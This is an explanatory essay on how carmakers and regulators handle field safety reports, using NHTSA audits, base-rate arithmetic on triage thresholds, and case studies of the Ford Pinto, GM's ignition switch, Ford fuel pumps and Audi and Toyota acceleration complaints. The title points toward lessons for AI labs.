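# Why organizations ignore safety signals from the field, and what that means for AI labs

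## How a user's report becomes a safety decision

Manufacturers learn about many dangers only after the sale, from the people who use their products. A field signal is any information from a product in use, such as a complaint, repair record, accident report or log, that may point to a hazard. Many field signals rightly lead to no action. Others describe a defect that goes on to kill people, and manufacturers have repeatedly held such signals for years before acting. General Motors (GM) began recalling 8.7 million American cars over a faulty ignition switch in 2014, some eleven years after the first reports reached the US regulator. Companies that run AI models also receive field signals, in the form of user complaints and conversation records, and have to decide which ones call for action.

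### The path of a report

Suppose a car's engine cuts out on a main road. The driver coasts to the side, restarts it, and tells the dealer the next morning. This event is a near miss, meaning that it could have caused harm but by chance did not.

Intake, the step at which someone receives and records a report, happens when the dealer's service adviser types a line into a repair order. The report can already be lost at this stage. If the technician can't reproduce the fault and returns the car, the manufacturer may receive nothing. If the technician replaces a part under warranty, the manufacturer receives a claim, but the claim may list a fuel pump without mentioning that the fault happened on a main road.

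A driver's complaint to the regulator can also be misfiled or too vague to judge. In the United States, the regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts*, a 2015 audit by the department's inspector general, describes a driver who complained in 2003 that a Saturn Ion's engine had shut off three times when a knee touched the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour. Contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches. The person who first screens complaints for NHTSA told the auditors that 50 to 75 percent name the wrong part and about a quarter contain too little detail to judge. According to NHTSA staff, some manufacturers used phrases such as "strange odor" in their own reports to keep incidents out of the fire category.

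The next step is triage, in which someone sorts reports by urgency and type and decides which ones to investigate. In 2014 a single NHTSA employee did the first sort. Nearly 78,000 complaints arrived that year, roughly 330 per working day, and the screener had only about half of each day for them. Assuming an eight-hour day, that left about 44 seconds per complaint. The screener passed about 10 percent to eight specialists, and nobody could be sure that anyone looked at the rest again. Sudden failures got priority, and engine trouble got low priority. A stall on a main road fits both descriptions, so its priority would have depended on how the driver worded the complaint.

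In an investigation, engineers try to establish whether the reports share a cause, which can take years. According to Ford's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V455* (2026), the company's Critical Concern Review Group began looking into a rise in warranty claims on fuel pump units in September 2022. Engineers took apart returned parts and found contamination in some of them, but could not confirm its source. Claims fell after the supplier changed its process, and in July 2023 the group closed the case because the failure rate was low, the failure could come on gradually, and Ford knew of no accident or injury. A year later, NHTSA opened its own evaluation after six complaints about the Ford Bronco losing power. Ford's group looked again in April 2025, this time sorting the claims by season, state and date of manufacture. Claims rose in hot weather, and the cars had all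 been built between July 2021 and July 2022, just after the supplier had altered how it made the part. Ford had held the production dates all along, though by 2025 it also had two more years of claims to compare with them.

Escalation means passing a case to someone with the power to stop, change or recall the product, or to warn others. (A recall is a maker's action to repair, replace or withdraw a product already sold.) At Ford, a Field Review Committee had that power, and it approved action on 850,318 vehicles on June 30, 2025. A case can be dropped before it gets that far because the person handling it leaves. At NHTSA in 2008, a screener who was monitoring a set of air bag failures quit, and the division chief did not reassign the task. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) found that 41 percent of the agency's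 records of potential defects lacked the score that staff use to rank them. Some of the unscored records concerned fires and fuel leaks.

Executives may then decide against a recall because of doubt or cost. If they approve one, notification follows. A US carmaker must tell NHTSA within five working days of when it knows, or should know, of a safety defect, and must write to owners within 60 days after that. Warnings do not always reach the driver. The lawyer's inquiry that GM commissioned, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), found that the company warned dealers about stalling in 2005 but sent consumers nothing at that point. Ford scheduled a first letter to owners for July 2025 and letters offering the repair for July 2026 onward. Federal law does not require owners to bring their cars in.

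### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

At each step, someone requires a certain amount or kind of evidence before the case moves on. This threshold allows two kinds of error: misses, where someone judges a real hazard harmless, and false alarms, where someone judges a harmless case dangerous.

Real hazards and harmless faults produce overlapping reports, so moving the threshold for investigation trades missed hazards against unnecessary investigations. A report of a stall from a failing fuel pump looks much like a report of a stall from an empty tank. If the maker investigates only stalls that a second person witnessed, it will dismiss failing pumps along with empty tanks. To reduce both errors at once, it needs better evidence, such as a stored fault code or the pump itself.

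NHTSA has told car owners that it requires no set number of reports before it investigates. Its staff weigh severity against frequency, so incidents can be less frequent and still prompt concern if the possible harm is greater. They use a grid printed in NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). The grid has five levels of frequency, based on a normalized rate of incidents over a defined period, and five of severity, based on the likely injury and the chance that the driver notices the fault in time. A failure that could kill and gives no warning rates yellow at the lowest frequency and red from the next level up. If the driver gets reasonable warning, the same failure doesn't rate yellow until the third level or red until the fourth. Failures likely to cause minor injuries never rate above yellow.

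Ford does not have to follow the grid, but the grid helps explain why Ford's belief that the pumps failed gradually mattered so much in 2023. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of the agency's investigation, some owners reported instead that the engine died without warning while they were driving and would not restart.

An invented example shows what a threshold does to the people who work behind it. A company receives 10,000 reports a month, of which 20 concern a real hazard. Its filter, which might be a clerk, a keyword search or a model, catches 90 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It flags 18 of the 20 real cases and 499 of the 9,980 others, 517 in all, so only 3.5 percent of the flagged cases are real. In general, if p is the proportion of reports that are real, c the proportion of real cases the filter catches and f the proportion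 of harmless ones it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged cases that are real = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

The share of flagged reports that are real is low mainly because p is 0.002. A filter that caught every real case would raise the share only to 3.9 percent. Halving the false alarms instead would raise it to 6.7 percent.

A reviewer thus opens about 29 files to find one real case. At half an hour per file, the reviews take about 260 hours a month, more than one and a half full-time jobs. A reviewer who dismissed every file unread would be right more than 96 percent of the time, and a manager who checked only accuracy would not notice. How the company divides the files also matters. Ten reviewers would each see about two real cases among fifty files, few enough to look like chance, whereas a single reviewer would see all eighteen stalls and could recognize a defect. *The Investigation Gap*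 (Patel, 2026), an opinion piece by a quality manager, argues that serious failures often begin with scattered signals that each stay below a threshold and that nobody connects. Patel offers no data, but the 2015 audit of NHTSA provides a little evidence. Half of the specialist screeners admitted that they did not consistently search for similar complaints, some because it took too long.

Two further settings of the same filter, equally invented, show the trade.

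| Filter | Real cases flagged | Real cases missed | False alarms | Share of flagged cases that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (catches 60%, wrongly flags 1%) | 12 | 8 | 100 | 11% |
| Middle (catches 90%, wrongly flags 5%) | 18 | 2 | 499 | 3.5% |
| Loose (catches 95%, wrongly flags 15%) | 19 | 1 | 1,497 | 1.3% |

The loose filter finds one more real case than the middle one but produces 998 more false alarms. The extra reviews are not worth doing for a rattling cup holder, but they may be for a fault that kills, provided that the company can staff them. If it cannot, the real cases wait longer for review.

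NHTSA's own figures suggest such a queue. By 2019 the agency judged that 32,482 of its 75,267 complaints, or 43 percent, needed further review, far more than the tenth that got past the first screener in 2014. Staff in the relevant divisions grew from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021, yet the agency opened about 17 preliminary evaluations a year from 2018 to 2021, compared with 18 before. Auditors sampled 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 and found that 26 had overrun their targets. Preliminary evaluations stayed open for 617 days on average, against a target of 120. NHTSA says it opens few formal investigations because it talks regularly with manufacturers, who now often recall cars before it needs to open one. Manufacturers carried out 966 recalls in 2019, which gives this explanation some support, but it does not account for the delays.

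### Who reports, and out of how many

Reports also go missing before intake because many people who have a problem never report it. Complaints to regulators are much rarer than complaints to sellers. Customer Care Measurement & Consulting's *Key Findings & Implications from the 2020 National Customer Rage Study* (2020) found that 72 percent of surveyed American households with a product or service problem had complained about their most serious one. Fraud victims complain less. Anderson's *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (2021) used three surveys by the US Federal Trade Commission and found that victims told anyone beyond family and friends in about 45 percent of cases. Far fewer complain to authorities. Raval's *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior* compared complaints with lists of known victims in four fraud cases and found several orders of magnitude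 fewer complaints than victims.

The Ford pump case shows the same drop in reports. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation, it had received 22 reports directly, while Ford had 1,103 and had paid 11,603 warranty claims. Not every claim means an engine died in traffic, but Ford clearly had far more evidence than NHTSA.

Medicine has studied underreporting longest. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review of practice, cites a systematic review that put underreporting as high as 94 percent. Even severe reactions often go unreported. Doctors and others reported only 4 percent of 674 Canadian cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, to the national program. At one Australian center, by contrast, 71.6 percent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. Because reporting rates vary so much, multiplying the number of reports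 by a standard factor cannot recover the true number of reactions. The often quoted estimate that 5 to 10 percent of drug reactions get reported dates from 2006, and *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* treats the real extent of underreporting as unknown.

A bare count also lacks a denominator. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that car model A draws 50 reports of stalling and model B draws 20. If a million people drive A and 40,000 drive B, then A has 50 reports per million cars and B has 500. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets over two million reports a year on medical devices. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, it warns that these reports cannot by themselves show how often an event occurs, partly because people underreport and partly because nobody knows how often the devices are used. Changes in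 a count over time mislead too. News coverage, a change in the law or the newness of a drug can alter how many reactions people report, as *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* points out, and no one can separate these effects afterward, so a jump in complaints doesn't necessarily mean that a product got worse.

A maker is better placed to calculate a failure rate because it knows how many units it sold. But a low rate can be too reassuring. Ford projects that 8.9 of every thousand fuel pump units in the recalled cars will fail within ten years or 150,000 miles, which comes to more than 7,500 failures across 850,318 vehicles.

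### Three ways to fail

When a maker misses a hazard, the cause may be incentives, triage or escalation. In an incentive failure, the decider loses more by acting than by waiting. In a triage failure, someone misclassifies the report, as when the Saturn complaint was filed under headlights. In an escalation failure, the report never reaches anyone who can act, as with the air bag cases whose screener left. These failures need different remedies, since a better complaint form will not persuade a manager who loses a budget by ordering a recall, and a fine on the company will not correct a wrong code in a database.

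Telling these failures apart takes evidence about what people knew. *GM Ignition Switch Recall*, a hearing record from the House Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee, quotes GM's reason for rejecting a repair, that "tooling cost and piece prices are too high", which sounds like an incentive failure. But Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, told the Senate that engineers argued over cost because they had not recognized the stalls as a safety matter. On his account, bad triage came first. A miss can also occur without any of the three failures, when competent people apply a sensible threshold to thin evidence. Ford's closing of the pump case in 2023 may be an example, and Ford still knows of no accident or injury from the defect.

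### What different evidence can show

Inquiries give the most detail. Valukas's team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents, and no outsider could reconstruct a decade of meetings without that access. But boards and legislatures order inquiries after disasters, so the published cases are the ones in which waiting turned out badly. Reports that looked just as alarming but came to nothing get no inquiry, so nobody can say how often a given warning sign precedes a real hazard. Hindsight also distorts inquiries, because an investigator who knows the answer reads the 18 real files and finds it hard to see how anyone overlooked them, while the reviewer at the time had 517 to sort through. Insider accounts share these limits and also depend on memory, often that of someone with a reputation to defend.

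Audits cover ordinary cases as well as notorious ones, which makes the NHTSA figures especially useful. But audits measure whether staff followed procedure, and a late or badly documented investigation may still reach the right answer. Recall statistics cover thousands of cases and can reveal patterns in delay, but they omit hazards that never led to a recall. Economic models show what a profit-seeking firm would do under stated assumptions. Experiments can isolate a single cause, but the volunteers usually have no career at stake. Surveys record what employees say they would report, which may differ from what they do.

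## Ford and General Motors: an insider's account and an inquiry

### Ford's recall office and the Pinto

Dennis Gioia triaged safety reports at Ford himself, whereas most accounts of triage inside a carmaker come from investigators who arrived after the deaths. Ford hired him in 1972, just after his MBA, and a year later made him field recall coordinator. He ran the current recalls and watched incoming reports for signs that Ford needed new ones. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (Gioia, 2013), a paper first published in 1992, he tries to explain why he did not recommend recalling the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and burn when another vehicle hit it from behind.

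Gioia inherited about 100 active recalls, more than half of them for safety. One concerned the front wheels of 12 heavy trucks, another the power steering pumps of millions of cars. There were also candidates for future recalls, and files of field reports about parts that had allegedly failed and caused accidents. A colleague said the office only had time to "put out the big fires and spit on the little ones". Gioia sometimes confused the facts of one case with those of another.

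Gioia treated a case as a problem if reports were frequent or if he could trace the cause directly. The Pinto met neither condition. A field representative wrote of Pintos "lighting up" in rear-end accidents, but only a few such reports came in, and the cars seemed simply to have burned after slow collisions. One report included detailed photographs of a burned-out Pinto in which several people had died. Gioia found it disturbing but filed it without flagging it. His rule did not include severity, which NHTSA's current grid uses alongside frequency.

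Later Gioia saw a burned Pinto at the depot where Ford inspected returned vehicles, which some staff called the "Chamber of Horrors". It revolted him, and he submitted the case for a first departmental review even though the file contained little evidence. His colleagues, who had not seen the car, wondered why he had raised it. Everyone, including Gioia, voted against recommending a recall.

The group did not know that Ford had crash-tested 11 cars before production. Eight suffered potentially catastrophic tank ruptures, and the three that survived all had some modification to protect the tank. Another part of the company therefore already had evidence of the traceable cause that Gioia's rule required. Once the test results reached the recall office, staff compared the Pinto with rival small cars, found it "merely the worst of a bad lot" by a modest margin, and again voted against a recall.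 The first vote looks like a failure to pass on information, but at the second the voters had the information and applied a threshold under which a danger common to all small cars could never justify a recall. Gioia defends such thresholds on the grounds that people accept some risk in cars, and that Ford could not have recalled every car with a potential fault and stayed in business.

Gioia explains his own conduct by saying he was following a script, a mental template for recognizing a kind of situation and responding to it. Nobody who reads hundreds of similar reports can think afresh about each one, so people rely on scripts and often miss a report that doesn't fit. Feelings might have interrupted the routine. Early in the job he woke at night wondering whether he had left some stranger at risk, but that faded, and after some months he suppressed such feelings as part of the routine.

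Gioia was writing some two decades after the events, as a scholar of scripts, and he concedes that his analysis might look self-serving. He also mentions that the oil crisis had brought the threat of layoffs and that the Pinto was one of the few Ford cars that suited the market, though he doesn't remember this influencing him. His best evidence of sincerity is that he owned a Pinto throughout and sold it to his sister. For several years he told his students that he had voted correctly, and then he changed his mind. Ford recalled the 1971 to 1976 models in 1978, three years after Gioia left and after NHTSA had determined that the car was defective.

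He doubts that a code of ethics would have helped, since codes are too general to attach to any particular script. He would rather train staff on cases that start normally and then break the pattern, so that they learn when to stop and think. He reports no test of the idea.

### The memo

The popular explanation of the Pinto is quite different. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) told readers that Ford waited eight years to make inexpensive improvements because an internal cost-benefit analysis, which put a price on human life, said they weren't profitable. Gioia's paper repeats the story and cites the magazine's reporter for it, although he describes no such calculation in his own office. Mother Jones (1977) also printed the figures:

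benefit = 180 deaths × $200,000 + 180 injuries × $67,000 + 2,100 vehicles × $700 = $49.5 million

cost = 12.5 million vehicles × $11 = $137.5 million

The fix would have paid for itself only if a life had counted for about $690,000, leaving the other figures alone.

The memo is genuine, but its heading refers to a static rollover test, which measures fuel leaking when a car turns over, whereas the Pinto's weakness was in rear impacts. It covers 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, and Ford had put only a little over two million Pintos on the road. In a 1991 article, "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case", the law professor Gary Schwartz explained that Ford prepared the analysis for NHTSA to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks, that it counted vehicles from every manufacturer, and that the $200,000 was NHTSA's own figure. He also found that in 1975 and 1976 Pintos made up 1.9 percent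 of the cars on American roads and had 1.9 percent of the fatal accidents that involved fire. They did worse than comparable cars in one narrow category, fire deaths after a rear impact.

None of this clears Ford. The company limited the Pinto to $2,000 and 2,000 pounds and began making the production tooling before crash tests showed the ruptures, so cost and haste shaped the design. Gioia writes that one modification to the tank would have cost $11, though this may be the rollover figure misapplied. But the legend wrongly makes the cost calculation part of the recall decision. If someone at Ford had weighed a recall against the deaths it would prevent, the failure would have been one of incentive. In Gioia's telling, the recall office never made that comparison.

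### GM's ignition switch, 2001 to 2006

Most of the story of GM's ignition switch is in two records, Anton Valukas's inquiry for GM's board and a Statement of Facts that GM admitted to federal prosecutors in 2015. The prosecutors attached the Statement to the *Verified Complaint* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2015). The two records describe most events the same way but differ on motives.

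The defect was that the key turned too easily from Run back to Accessory, the position between Run and Off. GM's specification called for a torque of at least 15 newton-centimeters, but in 2001 and early 2002 the supplier's tests repeatedly rated an early version of the switch "Not OK". The supplier warned the GM engineer in charge that a stiffer switch might strain other components, add cost and cause delay. He replied that he was tired of "the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on. The Valukas team could not find anyone else at GM who knew that the part fell below specification, according to Fortune (2014). Others may have had some indication, however, because the admitted facts include a GM pre-production report from July 2001 that noted weak force in the plunger, the spring-loaded pin that holds the key in position.

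Safety signals from the field began arriving almost as soon as the Saturn Ion went on sale in 2002. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could shut the car off while it was moving, which also cut the power steering and power brakes. GM employees who drove early Ions and Cobalts reported the problem, as did journalists at the Cobalt's launch. The reports reached the company, and GM opened its first engineering inquiry in November 2004.

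The engineers classed the stall as a customer satisfaction issue because they reasoned that a driver could still steer to the side of the road. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) quotes Valukas as saying that GM came to see the fault as "annoying but not particularly problematic". This was the triage error that led to the later decisions. If GM had classed the stall as a safety defect, it would have had to notify NHTSA and repair the cars. Instead, any repair had to be justified, and committees asked what the proposed fixes would cost.

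In March 2005 one of those committees looked at two "Best Solutions". Valukas observes that neither improved the switch itself. The inquiry closed that month without action because no proposal made "an acceptable business case". Each would take too long, cost too much and still leave some chance of the key turning. One manager, responsible for the Cobalt's performance, disagreed. He thought a sudden loss of power steering and brakes was a safety problem and that GM should fix it whatever the cost.

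A second inquiry followed in May 2005, after a customer complained and while GM was having to buy back Cobalts. The engineers decided to change the slot in the key's head to a hole. A key ring puts more torque on the switch when it pulls farther from the key's axis, and a hole would keep the ring from sliding out to the end of the slot. The change would have cost less than a dollar a car. GM adopted the idea, dropped it, and then made the change for the 2010 model year.

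GM's tests did not lead it to reconsider the classification. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that a product safety team tried to reproduce the complaints by driving around a company parking lot. In June 2005 two safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could easily switch the engine off. Driving around a parking lot can show whether the engine cuts out, but the danger was in what happened after it cut out at speed, as the Ion driver who complained to NHTSA in 2003 had found. GM then told the press that drivers could cut the engine by accident in rare cases, but that it did not consider this a safety concern. That summer the group that investigated faults in cars already on the road took the case to the first meeting of the recall process. Those present decided it wasn't a safety matter, and the case went no further.

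In February 2005, GM instead advised dealers to suggest that customers take unessential items off their key rings, in a notice that did not cover the Ion. A later bulletin covered the Ion and offered an insert that turned the key's slot into a hole, but only to customers who complained. By 2014, about 430 people had received one.

The February notice used the word "stall", but the bulletin that replaced it did not. The manager who controlled the wording left the word out to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, so any dealer who searched the bulletins for "stall" would miss it. Even if the manager thought stalls were harmless, he knew that the regulator might disagree.

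The engineers who classified the stalls in 2004 and 2005 did not realize that switching off the ignition also cut power to the module that fires the airbags. Valukas calls this amazing. According to the admitted facts, some GM employees had understood the connection by 2001, though they were apparently not the people judging the stalls. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), an American consumer group, argued that GM could have seen the danger without knowing about the airbags. A federal court had treated loss of power on the road as a hazard in a 1976 case against GM itself. And in May 2004, six months before the first Cobalt inquiry, GM had recalled some 2002 sport utility vehicles for stalling, after NHTSA surveyed 76 owners and all 76 called it a safety hazard. In GM's favor, NHTSA agreed in 2005 that stalls were not necessarily safety defects. But by early 2010 GM had recalled Cobalts over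 an unrelated loss of power steering and accepted that this alone was a safety defect, and still nobody reopened the case of the ignition switch, which caused the same loss.

### Airbags, lawsuits and the recall

In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorized a better one with a longer plunger but kept the old part number. Nobody could tell the two apart without opening them. GM's investigators found, as Ford's later did with the fuel pumps, that only cars built in a certain period had the problem, but they couldn't explain why because the parts records showed no change.

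By then people had died. An Ion driver was killed in July 2004 when her airbags did not deploy. In November 2004 an Ion passenger died in a crash in which the airbags also failed, and the driver pleaded guilty to negligent homicide. Anyone reading that file would have blamed the driver. The Ion's airbag module stopped recording when the car lost power, so it held no evidence to the contrary. The Cobalt's module did record the position of the ignition switch, and after a 16-year-old died in a Cobalt in Maryland in July 2005, it showed that the switch had been in the Accessory position.

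People outside GM were the first to connect the ignition switch to the airbag failures. After two teenagers died in a Cobalt in Wisconsin in October 2006, a police officer wrote in February 2007 that the switch seemed to have been in the accessory position, which kept the airbags from deploying. Indiana University researchers reached the same view that April and cited GM's own dealer bulletin. NHTSA asked GM about airbag failures in Cobalts and Ions that spring. GM assigned an airbag engineer to keep a list of crashes and put the matter into the first stage of its recall process, but the investigators did not follow up. GM kept its records of stalls separate from its records of airbag failures, and because it had classified the stalls as an annoyance, people investigating deaths had little reason to look at them. A GM lawyer forwarded the Indiana study to the investigators in July 2012, five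 years after it was written.

Meanwhile, GM was being sued over the deaths. By early 2011 some of its lawyers knew of an "anomaly" involving the ignition in several cases. Valukas told the Senate that outside counsel warned GM that year that it might be liable for punitive damages because it had left the problem so long. GM settled the case in question. The company's lawyer for airbag claims pushed for an investigation and got a meeting in July 2011. Before the meeting, the manager of the investigators called the problem "ugly". The investigator the manager assigned had made little progress by March 2012.

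A group of engineers visited a salvage yard, looking for an electrical fault, and one of them noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned. They sent a colleague to a bait and tackle shop for fish scales and measured the force needed to turn the key on several cars. They then found the old complaints and the 2005 bulletin in the records. A day later, the head of the investigators and GM's safety lawyer knew the probable cause. In May, tests with better instruments confirmed that the torque was weak.

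The people handling the case now knew the defect was deadly, but GM took about another 20 months to tell NHTSA. The staff kept the matter out of the formal recall process while they looked for an affordable remedy that customers would like, secured enough parts, and tried to explain why later cars were unaffected. The switch engineer misled them by denying that he had changed the part. In April 2013 a lawyer for the parents of a dead driver confronted him with X-rays of an old switch and a new one, and the next day he took two apart and saw the difference. GM settled for $5 million on the advice of its outside lawyers, who warned that the plaintiffs could argue it had "essentially" done nothing about a known defect for nine years.

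The case entered the formal process on November 5, 2013, after 804 days of investigation. Two days later GM told NHTSA that reaching a decision from that stage took an average of 13 days. This decision took 87 days. The director in charge argued that the "absolute last thing" GM should do was announce a defect it could not yet repair. The lack of a repair was a real consideration, but GM could have warned owners at any time to strip their key rings, advice it had given dealers in 2005. At least one more person had died since the spring of 2012. The first recall, on February 7, 2014, left out the Ion, the first car to carry the switch. GM added it on February 25 after criticism in the press, and by March the recall covered more than two million cars. Later ignition recalls of other models account for the rest of the 8.7 million.

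### Nods, salutes and words to avoid

*Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (NAFUSA, 2014) quotes a passage in which Valukas wrote that the ignition switch went through "an astonishing number of committees" but that he could not establish who had decided anything. GM staff had names for two habits that contributed to this. In the "GM nod", everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan and left with no intention of carrying it out. In the "GM salute", a person crossed their arms and pointed outward at others to show that the responsibility lay elsewhere. Both let a case move from meeting to meeting without anyone taking responsibility for it, which is a failure of escalation even when every attendee has the facts.

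A quality manager who had dealt with the Cobalt told Valukas's team that he was reluctant to push hard on safety because GM had driven his predecessor out of the job for doing so. The U.S. Senate hearing record *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015) reprints a magazine article about that predecessor, headlined "How General Motors Silenced a Whistle-blower".

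Both carmakers also restricted the words employees used. In 1973 Ford's legal office forbade the public use of "problem" and "failure", even in service bulletins, because they suggested an admission of fault. The approved word was "condition". In 2008 GM taught staff to write "issue", "condition" or "matter" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". Its training slides also warned against colorful terms such as "deathtrap". NHTSA published the slides in May 2014, when GM agreed to pay a $35 million penalty for reporting the switch defect late. Some GM employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any.

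A company has some reason to be careful about the wording of internal documents, since plaintiffs' lawyers read them aloud to juries and an engineer's joke about a death trap proves nothing about a car. But a coordinator triaging 100 open cases looks for cues in the wording, and the word "condition" gives none. GM also left the word "stall" out of its bulletin, so dealers missed a cue too.

### The critics and the prosecutors

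GM paid a law firm that already worked for it to conduct the Valukas inquiry. On the day the report came out, the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) called it "an elaborate whitewash" that blamed incompetent engineers, lawyers and middle managers. The group's most substantial complaint concerns 2,004 death and injury reports (2,039 in a later letter) that GM itself had filed with NHTSA about the recalled models through 2013. Valukas set them aside because nobody accused GM of failing to file them.

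These filings are claims, and many must describe ordinary crashes, so 2,004 is not an estimate of the harm done by the switch. They matter because explaining why GM missed the pattern would require knowing who read its largest collection of serious field signals and how they sorted it. The reporting system had no code for ignition switches. GM coded one stalled Ion, in which a woman and her four-year-old daughter died, under engine and engine cooling, and two fatal Cobalt crashes under "Unknown". NHTSA had the same data, and from 2004 to 2007 it asked GM for the records behind 17 of 19 death reports that the Center considered relevant. The Center also says nobody asked who chose the weaker of two plunger designs in 2001.

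The Center concluded that the report was meant to fend off prosecution. In September 2015 the Justice Department charged GM with concealing the defect from NHTSA and with wire fraud. Prosecutors chose those charges because Congress had set no criminal penalty for breaking the five-day reporting rule itself. They deferred the prosecution for three years in return for GM paying $900 million, accepting an independent monitor and admitting the facts. The agreement gives the Center's conclusion some support. Prosecutors cited GM's swift internal investigation as one reason for deferring, and they addressed the agreement to Valukas and two colleagues, who were acting as GM's lawyers.

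GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, took comfort from the Valukas report. According to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*, she noted that it revealed no conspiracy to hide the facts and no evidence that any employee had traded safety for cost. The prosecutors described a scheme to conceal the defect. Except for the omission of "stall" in 2005, the two accounts are mostly compatible until 2012, since a person who thinks a stall is harmless does not see a trade between cost and safety. After the salvage yard, the prosecutors' version is much stronger. In October 2012 GM managers assured NHTSA that their recall process was methodical and prompt while keeping a known deadly defect out of it. GM dealers kept selling used cars with the switch, about 800 in all, under a GM certificate that covered the ignition.

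Estimates of the deaths depend on the threshold for attributing a death to the switch. GM first acknowledged 13 and later 15, counting frontal crashes in which the switch may have kept the airbags from deploying. The compensation fund that GM set up under the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg used a more generous test and ignored any fault of the driver. Just Auto reports that the fund received 4,343 claims, 473 of them for deaths, and made 399 awards worth $594.5 million. It recognized 124 deaths and, as Fortune (2015) reports, 275 injuries. CNN (2015) adds that in 74 percent of those deaths the driver or passengers were partly responsible, for example because of drinking, speeding or not wearing a seat belt. GM and the fund could both have counted honestly. The 74 percent also helps explain the delay, because each of those crashes had another plausible cause.

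### What GM changed

GM dismissed 15 employees, disciplined five more and promised to act on all of Valukas's recommendations. In April 2014 it had also started "Speak Up for Safety", a program that invites employees to report hazards and recognizes those who do. In a speech that Automotive World printed, Barra told staff to contact her directly if they believed GM was mishandling a problem.

Barra's offer fits the failure better than the monitor's brief does. GM's employees had reported the stalls in 2004 and 2005, some after experiencing them, but the company had no way to reopen a classification once a committee had settled it. A direct line to the chief executive at least bypasses the committees. The monitor's brief addressed other problems. *United States v. General Motors Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) lists four tasks for the monitor, including checking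 whether GM passes allegations from lawsuits to the people who decide on recalls, and whether it corrects earlier assurances about safety.

There is little evidence that any of this worked. GM issued a record number of recalls in 2014, which Senator Claire McCaskill, who chaired the hearings, took as a good sign. The increase does suggest that GM had lowered its threshold for recalls, but a company already in disgrace also has good reason to clear its backlog at once. In October 2023, a car from Cruise, GM's robotaxi subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The Autopian describes an internal report in which Cruise's leaders, hostile to the press and to regulators, did not admit the dragging until they had to. Cruise had its own management, so the episode is weak evidence about engineers in GM's car business, but it is evidence against the idea that GM had learned to make its subsidiaries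 tell regulators bad news promptly.

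## Toyota and Audi: complaints whose cause was disputed

The GM drivers who complained of stalling described the fault correctly. Complaints of unintended acceleration, in which a car speeds up without the driver meaning it to, are harder to judge. Many of these drivers sincerely reported something that almost certainly did not happen, while others reported a lethal defect in similar words, so a company could not simply believe every complaint.

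### Audi and the wrong pedal

The National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* reports that in the 1980s NHTSA counted 556 complaints of unintended acceleration for every 100,000 Audi 5000s produced, compared with an average of 28 for all makes. In a typical complaint, the driver shifted out of park and the car shot forward or backward as the brakes seemed to fail. Volkswagen, which imported Audis, recalled the car in 1982 to keep the floor mat from catching the accelerator pedal and in 1983 to raise the brake pedal, but the complaints continued. In November 1986 the CBS program *60 Minutes* ran a report on the car titled "Out of Control".

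NHTSA asked the Transportation Systems Center, a laboratory in the same department, to investigate. The engineers looked for a set of faults that could open the throttle, disable the brakes and leave no physical trace. They found none, and concluded that drivers were pressing the accelerator when they meant to press the brake.

It was still unclear why Audi owners made the mistake about 20 times as often as other drivers. The engineers suspected the car, because its pedals and seats differed from those of American models and many of the drivers had not owned it for long. A defective idle-speed control also made the engine surge occasionally, which could have startled drivers into pressing the wrong pedal. The evidence for these links was weak, and news coverage had raised the complaint rate. But if the engineers were right, the car's design contributed to the drivers' errors, and a company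 that stopped its inquiry at "driver error" would miss a cause it could fix.

Audi eventually recalled cars to fit a shift lock, which keeps the lever in park until the driver presses the brake. A driver whose foot is on the wrong pedal cannot move the lever. The lock also helps if the engine surges by itself, because the driver's foot is already on the brake, which can hold a slow-moving car even against a wide-open throttle. Reports of sudden acceleration in parking lots and driveways fell substantially as more carmakers adopted the lock in the 1990s. By then Audi's American sales had fallen from about 74,000 cars in 1985 to about 12,000 in 1991.

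### The new Camry

Toyota redesigned the Camry for the 2002 model year and gave it an electronic throttle, in which sensors and a computer replace the cable between the pedal and the engine. NHTSA received 29 "speed control" complaints about the 2002 model in 2002. The 2001 model had drawn four in its own first year. Both counts come from the Toyota North American Quality Advisory Panel's *A Road Forward* (2011), the work of seven outsiders whom Toyota appointed after its recalls. (The panel's text gives both numbers for 2002, but its table puts the four in 2001.)

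The 29 complaints amount to 18 per 100,000 insured vehicle years (one car insured for one year). Owners of the same model filed 8,463 collision claims per 100,000 vehicle years. The panel makes this comparison to show how rare the complaints were, but the comparison also shows why crash statistics could not settle the dispute. If every complaint had been an extra crash, the collision rate would have risen by about 0.2 percent, too little to notice.

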